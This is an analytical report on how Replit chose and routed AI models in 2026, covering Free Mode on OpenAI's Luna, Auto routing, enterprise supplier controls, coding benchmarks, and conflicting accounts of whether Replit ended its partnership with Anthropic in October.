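Replit's menu lost its four Lite models, one of which was the ordinary version of Luna, but otherwise kept the same models. *What LLM Does Replit Use?* (2026), a guide from the software development firm RapidDev, has a table from the end of August that lists six models in Power and seven in Max. In July, Replit had listed the same six under Economy and the same seven under the old Power. Shortly before the launch, Replit had written that people who liked a cheap Lite model could still select it by hand in Power Mode, but RapidDev's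 table doesn't list those models there.

Core and Pro subscribers can choose a specific model by selecting Power or Max, opening the primary model menu and replacing Auto with its name. The choice applies from their next message.

Even then, the primary model does most of the task, but not all of it. A separate control called Effort has five levels, from Low to Max, that set how much the model reasons for each response. At higher levels, the agent also calls stronger models for hard requests, as it did with June's High Effort switch. Replit doesn't specify whether these models come from the same company as the primary model, so someone who picks GPT-5.6 Terra and raises Effort might have a Claude model do the hardest part.

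### How Replit picks a model

On 26 August, Replit launched intelligent model routing, which it labels Auto. Until then, the agent had chosen one model per request. With Auto, Replit can send different parts of the same job to different models as the work gets easier or harder, and it also sets the Effort level.

A focused request, such as changing the wording on a button, can go to a cheaper model, while a complicated one may need a more capable model. Replit bases the choice on its own tests of how models perform on real tasks. RapidDev notes that Replit hasn't published how it scores a request or which model Auto picks for a given task, so outsiders can't tell from the documentation whether a job would go to Sol or Claude.

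### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Core subscriber has built a booking app for a tennis club. A new session opens in Free Mode, and the subscriber asks the agent to change the calendar's colours and add a reminder email. The agent does both within the allowance and marks the work with a "Free" label.

The subscriber then asks the agent to take card payments, handle refunds and move all the existing bookings into the new system. Replit's routing classifies the request as better suited to a paid mode. The agent asks whether to use that mode, and Replit says nothing billable starts until the subscriber confirms. A subscriber who declines can still have the agent attempt the job in Free Mode, though a weaker model may need more attempts and use more of the allowance.

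If the subscriber agrees, a stronger model takes over and the work uses credits. That model may be GPT-5.6 Sol, the one OpenAI named at the launch, or another Max Mode option, such as Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3.

When the request is finished, the session returns to Free Mode, and the user gets the choice again at the next hard request. The agent sends the project's context with every call, so after the switch Luna has a record of the stronger model's changes and can continue from there. One model can't reuse text that another has already processed, so the first call after a switch has to process the history again. This is a reason not to switch back and forth for every small step.

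The accounts differ on how much control subscribers have. Forlini reported that the agent "automatically re-routes the request" and quoted Catasta as saying that it falls back into Free Mode "as soon as possible". She doesn't mention a confirmation. In its post about routing, Replit wrote that users "will be notified" when work moves to a mode that can cost money, and that they can override the move. According to the help page, users must agree before the switch.

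The difference affects how much work stays with Luna. People who don't read the notice will end up on a paid model if the agent switches unless they object, but they will probably stay in Free Mode more often if it waits for permission. The help page is probably the best guide to billing, because it is the most specific of the three and Replit answers a direct question about automatic charges there with "No". However, Replit wrote that page before the launch, and in the later documentation it promises only to let people know before a request starts to incur costs.

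Starter users don't get the same choice. They have to upgrade before they can use Power or Max Mode at all.

### Whether Free Mode runs on Luna alone

Replit's own documents don't quite match Forlini's report that Luna alone powers Free Mode. Two days after that report, Replit's changelog entry *August 21, 2026* (2026) described Free Mode as using Auto to select a model. A late November version of the documentation says that Free Mode "always uses intelligent model routing" and that users can't choose a model there manually.

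The ban on manual choice is easy to square with Forlini's report, since a mode with one model has nothing to choose from. The routing is harder to explain. RapidDev treats the difference as a change over time. It argues that Free Mode began with Luna, that routing arrived eight days later, and that nobody should now think of Free Mode as running on one fixed OpenAI model. That is sensible advice for today, but the dates don't quite work as an explanation. Replit was already describing Free Mode in terms of Auto on 21 August, five days before it launched intelligent model routing. (RapidDev also dates Free Mode to 18 August, a day before OpenAI and Fortune announced it.)

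It seems more likely that both descriptions were true in August. Auto could have had only one main model available in Free Mode, where its job was mainly to decide whether to suggest a paid mode. Replit would then not have needed separate documentation for Luna. The agent may also have used other small models for side jobs, as it did in 2025, and Catasta and Forlini may not have counted these as models that power the product.

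The documentation doesn't establish whether Free Mode has kept using Luna since August, because Replit's rules allow it to replace the model. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna is an obvious candidate, and Replit was already offering it to users' apps by 2 October. That switch would keep the work with OpenAI. Replit could also choose a cheap open model, which would take the work away from OpenAI, and subscribers might not notice.

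### What enterprise administrators can block

Since late August, Enterprise workspaces have started in Auto and have had no Free Mode, so Luna isn't the default for Replit's corporate customers. Employees can turn Auto off and choose from the models their company allows.

Replit introduced the controls for this in the same changelog as Free Mode. The August edition of Replit's *Enterprise model controls* describes settings for the account and for each workspace. At the account level, an administrator can enable all of a supplier's models, enable only selected ones, or disable the supplier. With the second option, each workspace can have its own list, so a company could allow a model for its design team and withhold it from its finance team. The company can't set different rules for groups within one workspace. Fast versions have a separate switch that covers the whole account.

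The November edition of Replit's *Enterprise model controls* states that Auto cannot route a task to a disabled supplier or model, even if it would be the best choice.

Replit words one important exception ambiguously: "At least one model from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google must remain enabled." This could mean one model from each of the three companies or one from the three combined. The next sentence allows administrators to disable "other providers", which suggests that at least one model from each of the three must stay enabled. On that reading, a company can block Moonshot or DeepSeek completely but must leave at least one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model enabled. An administrator with a legal reason to avoid one of the three would need to ask Replit what the rule means. The November edition still included the rule and still named Anthropic.

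Replit disables open models by default on Enterprise accounts, presumably including those from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Unless an administrator enables them, Auto will therefore choose mostly or entirely among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### The default and the menu

The model menu is a misleading guide to the August deal. Replit made OpenAI the default that month, but Anthropic's share of the menu rose from 41 to 54 percent. By the end of August, with the Lite models gone, Anthropic had seven of the 13 models and OpenAI had three.

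OpenAI gained more requests from being the default than it lost on the menu. To use a model from the menu, a subscriber has to leave Free Mode, spend credits and turn off Auto, the option Replit recommends. Replit chooses the model for everyone else. This also gives it more power over its suppliers, because it can move a large amount of work from one to another without removing any models from the menu or persuading users to change their habits.

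Some projects probably didn't switch to OpenAI's models right away. Replit wrote that new sessions would start in Free Mode but also that existing mode settings would carry over under the new names. It didn't explain how the two rules fit together. A subscriber who had been building in Economy may have found the same project in Power Mode, still paying with credits and using another company's model.

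People who choose their own models may also account for a disproportionate share of spending, because they are likely to have bigger jobs and use more expensive models. Suppose subscribers send 100 requests that use the same number of tokens, and 80 stay with Luna while 20 go to Sol. At August's list prices, Sol is 25 times as expensive as Luna, so Luna accounts for only about 14 percent of the spending. If those 20 requests went to a Claude model at Sol's price instead, OpenAI would still have 80 percent of the requests, but its share of the spending would fall from 100 percent to about 14 percent.

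The real numbers could be very different. Replit's documentation doesn't give the share of sessions that stay in Free Mode, how often people accept a paid mode, or which models Auto then uses. Finding out how much of Replit's work went to OpenAI would take usage records or bills from the model makers.

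## What Replit's tests and production data show

Usage records would show only how much of Replit's work OpenAI's models did. Replit's published evidence on quality consists of one figure about its routing system and two versions of an app-building benchmark. Outside groups have run similar tests on many of the same models.

### The 65 percent saving

When Replit launched intelligent model routing on 26 August, it reported that in testing, routing had matched the quality of "the previous version of Max Mode" while costing 65 percent less.

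Replit published no other details about the test, including what the tasks were, how many there were, how it measured quality, or which models the router chose. It also didn't specify whether the cost that fell was its own bill from the model makers or the credits that subscribers spend. One could fall without the other, because Replit sets its own charges. The baseline is also a little vague. The name Max Mode was only a week old, so "the previous version" probably means the setting as it worked before routing, when the agent picked one model for a whole request.

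A saving that large is plausible. Suppose the old Max Mode sent everything to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the router moved some of the work to Luna at a twenty-fifth of the price, with the number of tokens unchanged. Luna would have to take about 68 percent of the work to cut the bill by 65 percent. A model at half Sol's price would save only 50 percent even if it took all the work. So the router was either sending a lot of work to much cheaper models or using fewer tokens, perhaps by lowering the Effort level.

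*Partial Routing* (2026) reports a similar result. A lead model built 15 apps from Replit's public benchmark, first alone and then with the option of handing off parts of the work. Alone, it scored 74.3 at a cost of $1.07. With the option to hand off work but no guidance on when to do it, it scored 73.3 and cost 40 percent less, at $0.64. The best version with guidance scored 88.1 at $0.60. These scores come from a single run, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they show that an agent can save a lot of money by handing off work without obviously building worse apps.

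The 65 percent figure isn't evidence for OpenAI in particular. Five of the seven models on the Max menu in late August came from Anthropic, so some of the saving may have come from moving work to OpenAI's cheaper models. But Replit could also have saved money by moving work from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, or to Google's models. Replit also compared against its most expensive setting, which makes a large saving easier to find. It was advertising a new feature, and as a reseller it gains when customers believe a cheaper model will do the job just as well.

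### ViBench

Replit has been much more open about ViBench, its benchmark for building whole apps. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Replit, Georgian AI Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, draws its tasks from production traces, the records of what Replit's users had asked the agent to do. The tasks cover 15 web apps and describe only what a user should be able to do, so a model can write the code in any way.

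An AI evaluator then opened each finished app in a browser and tried to use it. Its results matched those of human experts on 99 percent of 1,082 test steps. The main score, Pass@1, is the share of apps that work completely on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 42 percent, while no open-weight model scored above 12 percent. The study covered 105 finished apps, and even if each model had built that many, the gap between the top two would be only about four apps, too few to show that Anthropic's model was better. Both models were out of date by August.

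Zhong and colleagues found that models added features to a working app more easily than they built one from scratch. But seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own earlier code, because their mistakes accumulated. Replit's customers routinely build this way, making one request after another.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) centres on that process. Catasta published it on 3 November, after Masad had announced the break with Anthropic. The new version has 17 products modelled on widely used software, and each grows through about 14 feature requests. The evaluator checks each product only when it is finished, using an average of 32 test plans, and a build must pass every plan to pass overall.

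Catasta tested nine models. The three strongest passed up to 98 percent of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. None of the open-weight models delivered a fully working product in any build.

The strict rule magnifies small differences between models. If a model passes 98 percent of plans and its failures are spread at random, it will get all 32 right about 52 percent of the time. At 95 percent, that falls to 19 percent. Two models with almost the same scores on ordinary tests could therefore perform very differently for a customer who needs everything to work. The rule also makes the score sensitive to evaluator errors, since one wrong verdict can fail a whole product. Catasta writes that he validated the grading to keep the strict score reliable.

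The headline results group the three strongest models together, so they don't show whether Sol, Astra or a Claude model served Replit best. Any answer could also go out of date quickly. Across three releases of one model family, Pass@1 on the benchmark's public products rose from 3 to 53 percent, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. Those percentages would fit 32 builds per model, four of each public product, with one success for the oldest model and 17 for the newest. This sample size is only a guess from the rounding, but if it is right, the 53 percent has a margin of about 17 points either way.

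Catasta is not a neutral judge, because he is Replit's president and promoted the OpenAI partnership to Forlini in August. But Replit uses ViBench 2.0 to select its own models, so a biased test would cost it money. Outsiders can check some of the work, because Replit released eight of the products with the software that runs and grades the builds.

Replit held back the other nine. This is sensible, since model makers could otherwise train on them, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the results on those products. The tests on "real tasks" that Replit mentions in its routing post are also private. Rockweew reports that in October Masad gave performance as one of his reasons for the change. To the extent that he relied on private tests, outsiders can't verify that reason.

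### How outsiders rank the same models

The closest independent equivalent is Vibe Code Bench (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 web app descriptions introduced in March. Four of its five creators work at Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Each description is under a page long and avoids technical language. The model has up to five hours to build each app, with test versions of services such as a database, card payments and email. A browser agent then runs 20 to 60 tests on the app.

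The score is the average share of tests that an app passes, so a model gets credit for an app that mostly works. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) has these results, as of 3 December, for models close to Replit's choice that autumn:

| Model | Score | Cost per app | Minutes per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.7% | $33.37 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.5% | $35.77 | 96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5% | $38.51 | 39 |
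| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.6% | $6.07 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.3% | $41.71 | 62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.1% | $6.23 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.6% | $26.36 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.3% | $1.35 | 37 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 were about equal. Astra scored a point lower and cost 15 percent more, even though it used less than a third as many tokens. OpenAI had a real advantage with GPT-6.1 Sol, which Replit added on 2 October. Sol came within four points of Fable 5.1 at less than a fifth of the cost. A company that paid for both would have had good reason to try Sol first and keep Fable 5.1 for the jobs Sol couldn't do.

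That is a reason to use Fable less, but not necessarily Anthropic's other models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same cost, and Replit added Haiku to the agent sometime between late September and the end of October. After that, cost and performance on this test no longer favoured OpenAI among the cheaper models, except for anyone willing to accept Luna's lower score.

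Replit could not have used these exact scores in October, because Vals AI introduced a stricter grader on 23 November and re-graded apps the models had already built. A test now passes only if every step succeeds, whereas 90 percent used to be enough. Vals AI also runs all the models in OpenHands, a general-purpose agent framework, while Replit tunes its agent's instructions to each model. Vals AI lists no margins of error beside the scores, so a gap of one or two points may mean nothing.

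Newer models follow the same general pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 83.5 percent, at $22.13 per app. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 79.5 percent at $3.23 per app, about a seventh of the price.

Google's *Android Bench 2.0* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1. It has 30 long programming tasks for Android, and Google ran each model in its maker's own coding agent:

| Model | Tasks solved | 95% range | Cost of a full run | Cost per solved task |
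|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.7% | 18.7–47.3% | $215 | $22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.0% | 13.3–42.0% | $376 | $45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.7% | 10.7–36.0% | $493 | $72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.0% | 7.3–29.3% | $93 | $17 |

The last column is derived from the others. Here Astra is cheaper and slightly more successful than Fable 5.1, the reverse of Vals AI's result, but the ranges overlap so much that neither order means much. Like Catasta, Google found a big gap between nearly finishing tasks and finishing them. Astra and Fable 5.1 each got about 82 percent of the way through the tasks on average but completed fewer than a third of them.

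Astra was faster than Fable 5.1 in both tests. It took about two-thirds as long per app in Vals AI's test, and 7.9 hours on Google's 30 tasks, compared with 22.2 for Fable 5.1. Faster builds would help Replit, although Catasta ranked speed well behind cost and performance in 2025.

Vals AI doesn't list the GPT-5.6 models that Replit was using in August. The best comparison of those models comes from the makers of Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications. They ran each model 63 times on coding tasks within the framework, a narrower job than building a whole app. In its August results, Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 92 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 84 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 73 percent. Luna's runs cost 91 cents in total, compared with about $33 for Sol and about $120 for Opus.

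Replacing Opus 5 with Sol would therefore have saved 73 percent in this test, more than Replit claimed for routing, but accuracy would have fallen by eight percentage points. The gap is five runs out of 63, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

On 2 September Ruby on Rails (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1, which matched Opus 5's 92 percent at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Fable 5.1 also completed a task that Fable 5 had failed three times, apparently because the task's wording resembled a security report. At those prices, Sol cost less than half as much as Fable 5.1.

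Luna's result is the most relevant to Free Mode. It scored slightly higher than the 70 percent of Claude Sonnet 5, which Replit had been offering in a paid setting. Subscribers who moved from Sonnet 5 to Free Mode may have lost very little quality on small, well-defined changes. Building whole apps is harder for a cheap model, and even the newer GPT-6 Luna is 13 points behind Fable 5.1 on Vibe Code Bench.

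Outside test results differ most clearly from Replit's on open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 90 percent on the Rails tasks, just behind Opus 5, and was also within two points of Opus 5 at Vals AI. Catasta found no open-weight model that could deliver a single complete product. Both findings can be right, because the outside tests give partial credit or set shorter tasks, while ViBench 2.0 fails a build for one broken feature, which Replit's customers presumably care about.

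### A week of production for each model

Records of what happened when customers used each model show what tests on invented products can't fully show. Replit's engineering post of 29 September 2026, "Free the models", reportedly tabulates a week of production data from its agent for each of Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If so, the agent itself used Astra, and Astra was more than an option for customers' own apps, which Replit's changelog leaves unclear.

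It would also mean that Replit kept giving Anthropic new work after the August deal. The Rails results of 13 August did not include Fable 5.1, but those of 2 September did, so Replit's week with the model very probably came after the partnership began.

However, results from separate weeks are a poor way to compare the models' quality, because the mix of easy and hard requests can change. Suppose two models each complete 90 percent of easy requests and 50 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of requests are easy in the first model's week, it completes 82 percent of its requests. If only half are easy in the second model's week, it completes 70 percent, and the table would show a 12-point gap between two equally good models.

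Something similar could easily have happened at Replit. People who try a new flagship model in its first days may bring harder projects than those already using the old one. Replit also introduced Free Mode and automatic routing within a week of each other in August. As routine requests moved to cheaper models, a larger share of the requests left on the expensive models would have been difficult, and the average cost per request on those models could have risen even if the models themselves hadn't changed.

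An online A/B test avoids most of these problems. The company randomly assigns similar users to two versions of the agent during the same period, so different results are more likely to come from the model. According to *Partial Routing*, Replit uses such tests alongside ViBench to vet changes to its production agent. A test that split users between Fable 5.1 and Astra would provide much better evidence for choosing a supplier than using each model for a week.

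## What was said in October and how far the August deal led to it

In mid-October 2026, Masad said on stage at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco, that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic. According to Rockweew, whose article draws on TechCrunch's, he gave cost, performance and partnership as his reasons for making OpenAI the default. He said he thought ChatGPT was better now, and he mentioned public and private benchmarks on which OpenAI's Sol and Astra models beat their competitors at building applications from scratch.

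He also said that Replit had until recently been one of Anthropic's five largest customers. Rockweew cites a report in the business magazine Inc. that working with Anthropic helped Replit increase its revenue tenfold.

### The denial and the clarification

The reports give different dates for Masad's appearance. Rockweew gives Thursday 17 October, but the 17th was a Saturday. EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* places him at a San Francisco conference, probably the same one, on Thursday 15 October. The Arabic-language news site البديل had published the story by 2:23 p.m. San Francisco time on 16 October (*مسعد ينهي شراكة Replit مع Anthropic ويتجه لـ OpenAI*, 2026), so Masad spoke on the 15th or 16th.

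EconoTimes covers his account of how Replit's agents gather information for its support staff but doesn't mention Anthropic. If the article describes the same appearance, the remark about Anthropic was part of a wider conversation about running the company.

The denial followed almost at once. البديل already mentions reports that the partnership was partly continuing. Rockweew cites people close to "the company" who insist that the partnership is still in place, but doesn't name them or specify whether the company is Replit or Anthropic.

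After the panel, Masad qualified his statement, according to Rockweew. He said that Replit remained neutral between model makers and that users could still choose Claude or any other supported model. He also said OpenAI was now the preferred partner for powering Replit Agent because of performance, economics and the strength of the partnership. Rockweew published this on the evening of 17 October in San Francisco, so the clarification came within about two days of the original remark. The article quotes nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI, and there is no sign of a public reply from either company.

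### A named executive against unnamed insiders

Masad knows which contracts Replit has, and he spoke publicly under his own name, so a false statement could embarrass him. The insiders took no such risk, and readers can't judge how much they knew. An insider at Anthropic would have an obvious interest in denying the loss of a large customer, while one at Replit might have worried about subscribers who rely on Claude.

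Masad had reasons to exaggerate, though. He was promoting a company he had just launched a product with, and a public threat to leave a supplier can help in price negotiations. He also spoke loosely, saying "ChatGPT" when he evidently meant the models Replit buys from OpenAI, and he may have been just as loose about what it means to work with a company.

His clarification deserves more weight than the stage remark. It is more specific, subscribers can check part of it by opening the model menu, and it is closer to the insiders' position, even though that weakens his own headline claim. But it leaves open whether Replit still has an agreement with Anthropic, which the insiders dispute.

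The number of outlets that carried the story adds little support for it, because Rockweew names TechCrunch as its source and the Arabic report may well draw on the same article. Rockweew's summary calls the partnership "officially" over but cites no official document.

### What "no longer working with Anthropic" could mean

Masad's remark could mean that Claude was no longer available on Replit, that it was no longer the default, or that Replit and Anthropic no longer had a commercial partnership. The evidence differs for each.

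Claude was still available on Replit in December. At 03:54 UTC on December 2, Replit posted a notice on its status page about problems with Anthropic models. Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026), a copy of that notice on an outage-tracking site, lists Replit Agent as the affected component and rates the incident as minor. Replit had found the cause and was releasing a fix. A second tracker describes the Anthropic models on Replit as degraded (outages.live's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026)).

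Both trackers rely on Replit's status page, so they count as one source, though a very good one. Replit would have had no reason to announce a fault in Claude models if it had stopped offering them nearly seven weeks earlier. The notice doesn't show which models were affected or how many people were using them.

In November, Replit's rules for enterprise administrators still listed Anthropic among the suppliers whose models administrators could or had to leave enabled. Individual subscribers may see a different selection. In September, Replit told them to rely on the list inside the product because availability can vary between accounts.

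A change to the default most closely matches Masad's clarification, but exactly what changed in October is hard to identify. Most new sessions on the Core and Pro plans had probably started with OpenAI's Luna since August, because Free Mode was the default on those plans. Yet Rockweew writes that Anthropic remained the basis of the platform until October. These can both be true if Claude still handled most of the paid work, in which case the October change would then have concerned Power and Max Mode.

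Those modes default to Auto, and Replit hasn't published which models Auto uses most. Replit could have moved most of the difficult work from Claude to OpenAI without visibly changing the menu, or it could have moved very little and given the new arrangement a more impressive name.

A few small clues fit a gradual move towards OpenAI that began before October. In April, Replit ran the agent's top setting on Claude Opus 4.7, and in July it labelled Claude Fable 5 "Recommended" in its design tool. By 8 September, the picture of the Max Mode menu in Replit's documentation showed GPT-5.6 Sol selected. The picture is weak evidence of a policy, since somebody had to select a model for it.

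Two weeks after Masad's statement, Replit added GPT-6.1 Terra to Power Mode. Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026) describes it as an option for Pro and Enterprise users. Core subscribers didn't get it, and Replit presented it as one more model to choose from.

Rockweew expects the loss of the default to drastically reduce Anthropic's traffic and revenue from Replit. That is plausible, but the article has no figures, and the effect depends on how much paid work Auto has moved.

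As long as customers can use Claude, Replit has to pay either Anthropic or a cloud company that resells Anthropic's models. Replit used to buy Claude through Google Cloud. If it still does, Masad could truthfully say that Replit had no dealings with Anthropic, and an insider could also truthfully describe a continuing commercial partnership, since Claude was handling customers' requests and Anthropic was earning money from them.

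Replit's ties to Anthropic went beyond buying tokens. Anthropic had given Replit early access to new features, and since June people could use Replit from inside Claude. It is unclear whether either arrangement continued after October. Replit added new Claude models to its agent that autumn, but a company can do that as an ordinary customer. Whether the two are still partners is the only part of the dispute that public evidence can't settle.

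The words "until recently" in Masad's remark about the five largest customers suggest that Replit's spending on Claude had already fallen by mid-October. If so, he was describing a change that had largely happened. But Replit could also have dropped out of the top five without spending less, if other customers grew faster.

### The case that August prepared the switch

The reasons Replit gave in October resemble those it gave in August, but they refer to different models and different work:

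| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Sol and Astra |
| Type of work | Chat, plans and routine building | Building applications from scratch |
| Quality | Good enough for many tasks | Better than competitors |
| Cost | Luna's price cut made Free Mode affordable | Economics favoured OpenAI |
| OpenAI's position | Supplier of the model behind Free Mode | Preferred partner for the whole agent |

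The best evidence of a link is that Masad included the strength of the partnership among his reasons. Cost and performance would have been reasons to use OpenAI's models even if the companies had announced nothing in August, but the partnership took its public form with that launch. By citing it, Masad was in effect crediting the August deal in part.

The August deal could also have led to the October announcement for practical reasons. Catasta had explained in 2025 that each model needs its own tuned instructions. Once Luna was handling routine requests from Core and Pro subscribers, Replit's engineers had a strong reason to tune the agent for OpenAI's models and study where they failed. Some of that work would probably carry over to Sol and Astra. Replit would also have become a larger customer of OpenAI, which could have earned it more attention and perhaps lower prices. None of these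 steps is documented, but each is normal for a company that makes a supplier's product its default.

The promise of further joint launches also supports this conclusion, because a company that expects to release several products with one model maker has a reason to make that maker its preferred partner, even if no contract requires it.

Cost ties the August deal to Masad's October announcement less closely than it seems to. Forlini reported that Luna's price cut helped convince Replit to use that model, but the cut didn't lower Sol's price. The cost argument for OpenAI's stronger models improved later. At the start of October, the newsletter *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) repeated a claim that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra for coding at about a fifth of the cost. Replit added GPT-6.1 Sol on 2 October, two weeks before Masad's announcement.

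### The case against

No known term of the August deal required Replit to stop using Anthropic's models or use them less. If a secret term did, Replit did not comply promptly. It evidently used Claude Fable 5.1 for a week of production work after the deal, and it was still adding new Claude models in the autumn.

Replit's other decisions in August also don't fit well with a plan to drop a supplier. A week after the OpenAI launch, Replit introduced its router, which could send work to any maker's model. It also kept a manual menu, where most of the Max models came from Anthropic. The router made it easier to switch to OpenAI later, but it would have made switching to Anthropic or Google just as easy.

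Without the partnership, OpenAI would still have released Astra in September and GPT-6.1 Sol around the start of October, and Replit could have bought both at the public price. Replit could also have launched Free Mode alone, since it was already offering Luna in its cheapest setting in July and OpenAI cut the price for everyone. So the two main factors in the October decision, better models and lower costs, didn't depend on the August deal. The partnership probably affected how quickly Replit moved and how much it said publicly. A company with no special tie to OpenAI might have changed its router's settings without announcing it.

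### Stronger models after August

Astra is the most obvious alternative cause of Masad's October remarks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two weeks after the Free Mode launch. Masad named it in those remarks, so his argument about performance rested partly on a model that no customer could use when the partnership began.

GitHub (2026), which added Astra to its Copilot assistant on 4 September, also noticed the improvement. In its own tests, the model planned its work, checked it along the way and confirmed the result before finishing a task. It did better on long coding tasks than earlier OpenAI models and needed fewer steps. Both help an agent that builds whole applications, since every extra step means another paid call to the model. But GitHub compared Astra only with OpenAI's older models, so its tests don't show whether Astra was better than Claude.

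Masad made a stronger claim, that OpenAI had overtaken its competitors. The public evidence supports him better on cost than on quality. On Vibe Code Bench, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol score slightly below Claude Fable 5.1, but Sol is far cheaper. His private benchmarks may have shown a clearer lead. "Sol" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI had by then released three versions that differ a lot in cost.

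Even so, the dates support this explanation. Replit kept using Claude as the main model for its paid work through the August launch, and announced the change only after OpenAI had released two strong new models in about a month.

### Rivalry and the risk of losing a supplier

On 11 June, a briefing listed in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* described partners and customers as increasingly fearful of Anthropic's power and of its launch of apps that compete with theirs. Replit was in that position because Anthropic sells a coding agent and a design tool. Masad had complained in August that Claude Code copied Replit's ideas.

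Rivalry with Anthropic is a good reason for Replit to depend less on it, but not to depend more on OpenAI, which is also a competitor. If rivalry were the only concern, Replit would have had more reason to spread its work more evenly among several suppliers, or to move to open models it could run itself. The rivalry may have affected Masad's tone more than his choice, since a chief executive who sees a supplier as a rival has less reason to soften the news that he is moving work elsewhere.

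Suppliers can also cut off a coding company. On 28 August, nine days after the Free Mode launch, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought Cursor for $60 billion, and that OpenAI cited a lack of trust after alleged contract violations by Musk's companies. According to Dobler's *Warum entzieht OpenAI Cursor den Modellzugang?* (2026), access was to end on 12 November, so Cursor had about eleven weeks to prepare.

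OpenAI named a contract, a reason and a final date for removing its models from Cursor. Masad gave reasons for leaving Anthropic, but the reports of his remarks mention no contract or final date, and Claude was still running on Replit in December. OpenAI's decision on Cursor also showed that it would withdraw its models from a coding tool when it distrusted the owner. Replit had no such owner, but the decision gave it another reason to keep Claude available as a substitute.

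Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut Windsurf, another coding tool, off from Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025)). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

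That precedent raises the possibility that Anthropic pulled away from Replit because of the August deal, and that Masad presented the result as his own decision. The deal would then have led directly to what he said in October, but little evidence supports this. OpenAI was Replit's supplier and was not known to be buying it, and Replit kept receiving new Claude models. Anthropic could have withdrawn something less visible, such as early access or a discount, but neither company has mentioned this.

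The evidence suggests that the August deal made the October change easier and more public, but that OpenAI's September and October models did more to cause it. If so, the change is reversible. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which costs less than its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and produces output up to 30 percent faster (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Those rates are still twice what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol during a promotion. But if Masad chose OpenAI mainly for cost and performance, Replit now has a reason to test whether some of its hardest work should go back to Claude. If Replit keeps that work with OpenAI even where Claude proves the better value, the partnership will look like a more important cause than it does now.
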